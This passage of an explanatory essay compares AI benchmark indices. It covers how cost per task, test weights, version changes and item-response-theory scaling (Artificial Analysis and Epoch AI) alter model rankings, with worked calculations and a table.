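Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol tie at a penalty of about 0.31 points per dollar, so Fable is the better choice for someone who would pay more than about $3.20 per task for each extra point. An engineering firm might pay $26 for a task that would otherwise take an employee a day, but a company that answers a million customer questions a month would not.

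This difference between users is the best argument for separate figures, because any built-in rate would be wrong for many users. A score that included cost would also rise whenever a company cut its prices, even though the model had not improved.

The argument for including cost in a single number is that most people look only at the ranking, and a ranking that ignores cost favours whoever spends the most. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so scores alone can give a "warped picture" of what a dollar buys.

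If a ranking includes cost, the cost of a finished task is a better measure than the price of a token. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that token prices kept falling but the cost of a finished task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens.

Artificial Analysis plots score against cost and marks the models that no other model beats on both. This is the dominance rule from the HELM section, applied to two components. In November, most of the marked models were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta. When the chart used output tokens instead of cost, Claude Fable 5.2 was the only marked model not from OpenAI. The chart doesn't require an exchange rate between points and dollars, but readers still have to choose among the marked models.

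### Other weights, same results

The launch results from October contain enough detail to test the weights. They include totals and both science scores for the three leading models and for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the models with downloadable weights (though its weights came out a week later). For Claude Opus 5.5, the science score is

0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8

Its total is 58, so the average of its other three categories must be

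(58 − 0.25 × 59.8) / 0.75 = 57.4

If science had 40% of the weight and the other categories 20% each, the model's total would be 0.4 × 59.8 + 0.6 × 57.4, or 58.4. The table shows the same steps for all four models.

| Model | Science | Other categories | Science at 10% | Science at 25% (official) | Science at 40% | Science at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 58 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
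| GPT-6 Astra | 66.6 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 57 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.4 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 55 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 46 | 44.5 | 41.4 |

GPT-6 Astra passes Opus 5.5 once science counts for more than about 35%. The published totals are whole numbers, so Opus's actual lead could be anything from almost zero to almost two points, which puts the threshold between 25% and 42%. Astra's physics score comes from its high setting instead of its maximum one.

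The lead is also small compared with the noise. With 70 tasks, a score of 60% on Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, equivalent to nearly one point on the index. Kimi's place is much more certain, since it comes last of the four at every weight in the table.

The choice of questions also changes the effective weights. Artificial Analysis scores CritPt on 40 of its 70 problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra leads Opus by 11 points on the 40. If both models solve all of the other 30, Astra's lead on the full set would be 6.3 points. In that case, dropping the easy problems gives CritPt 75% more influence on the order of these two models, though its official weight is still 10%.

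Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real work. In its finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. This index is more useful to an accountant than the general one, where physics problems count for twice as much as reading long documents.

Other benchmarks use entirely different components. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where its builders expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index.

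### What a new version does to the order

The tests in the index change often. Artificial Analysis released version 4 in January 2026 and 4.1 in June. A minor update in August mostly replaced the grading models, and Artificial Analysis reported slightly higher scores and largely the same ranking. In September, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that Artificial Analysis said had become too easy. Version 5.0 followed less than two months later and added two tests, revised three and removed three.

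The change to version 5.0 reversed the order of two leading models. At its release in early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Under version 5.0, Astra scored 57 and came second, while Fable 5.1 was outside the top three and so had at most 55. Astra therefore gained at least seven points relative to Fable 5.1 through changes in the tests and how Artificial Analysis ran them.

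Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 to 12 points behind in version 5.0. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 3.8 points of the new gap to Claude Opus 5.5, HLE-Diamond for 3.1 and CritPt for 1.6. Kimi has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, so giving that test more weight would have narrowed the gap.

The cost figures also depend on the version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed a cost of $1.67 per task under version 4.1.1, and the launch figures for version 5.0 listed $6.24, at the same price per token. The tests had changed, and the averaging may have changed too. In June, Artificial Analysis divided a model's total cost by the number of tasks. It now weights each test's cost by the test's share of the index.

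These jumps make the Intelligence Index unsuitable for measuring progress over several years. Artificial Analysis therefore launched the Progress Index alongside version 5.0. It puts old and new models on one continuous scale, where scores can exceed 100. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that on December 3 Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337.

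He converted the scores into a time lag by finding the first proprietary model to reach Kimi's level. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. A three-month lag is easier to interpret than a gap of 3 or 12 points, depending on the version, but the lag also depends on when companies choose to release their models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating ability and difficulty

The research organisation Epoch AI makes an index that deals with changing tests statistically. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale without requiring every model to take all of them. According to the blogger datamager, it covers more than 50 benchmarks and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the approach. In its basic form,

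expected score of model m on test b = σ[α_b × (C_m − D_b)]

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on the test rise with ability. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a test in place of the second competitor. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have an α of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model U scores 73% on the easy test, which implies an ability of 1.0. Model V has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. A third model scored 50% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one, so its ability is 0 and the hard test's difficulty is about 1.5. V therefore has an ability of about 1.5 and ranks above U, although its raw score is 23 points lower.

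This comparison isn't possible with fixed weights, which require every model's result on the same tests. The statistical scale also still works when new tests replace ones that have become too easy, as long as enough models have taken both. Epoch AI uses its index to follow trends over several years, and has estimated from it that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

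The builders of the Intelligence Index chose to give coding 25% of the weight. In the statistical model, by contrast, a test has more influence on the estimates if its scores closely follow the ability that the other tests measure. A test of an unusual but valuable skill may therefore have little influence.

The formula also predicts that a model with greater ability will score higher on every test, just as the Bradley–Terry model rules out circular results. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and trails it by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. With a single ability score, one of those results would count as an error, even though the difference may be what a buyer needs to know.

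Estimates from such a model are uncertain, especially for language models with few results. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between language models. Whoever builds the index still has to choose the tests. Datamager, who recalculated Artificial Analysis' data on a continuous scale, suggests always keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models and letting no test supply more than 40% of the measurement. Only two of the tests were hard enough at the time.

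The gaps in quality between models are less certain than their order. Zhu also estimated model quality from patterns of benchmark results, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The order of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the gaps changed enough to alter the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.
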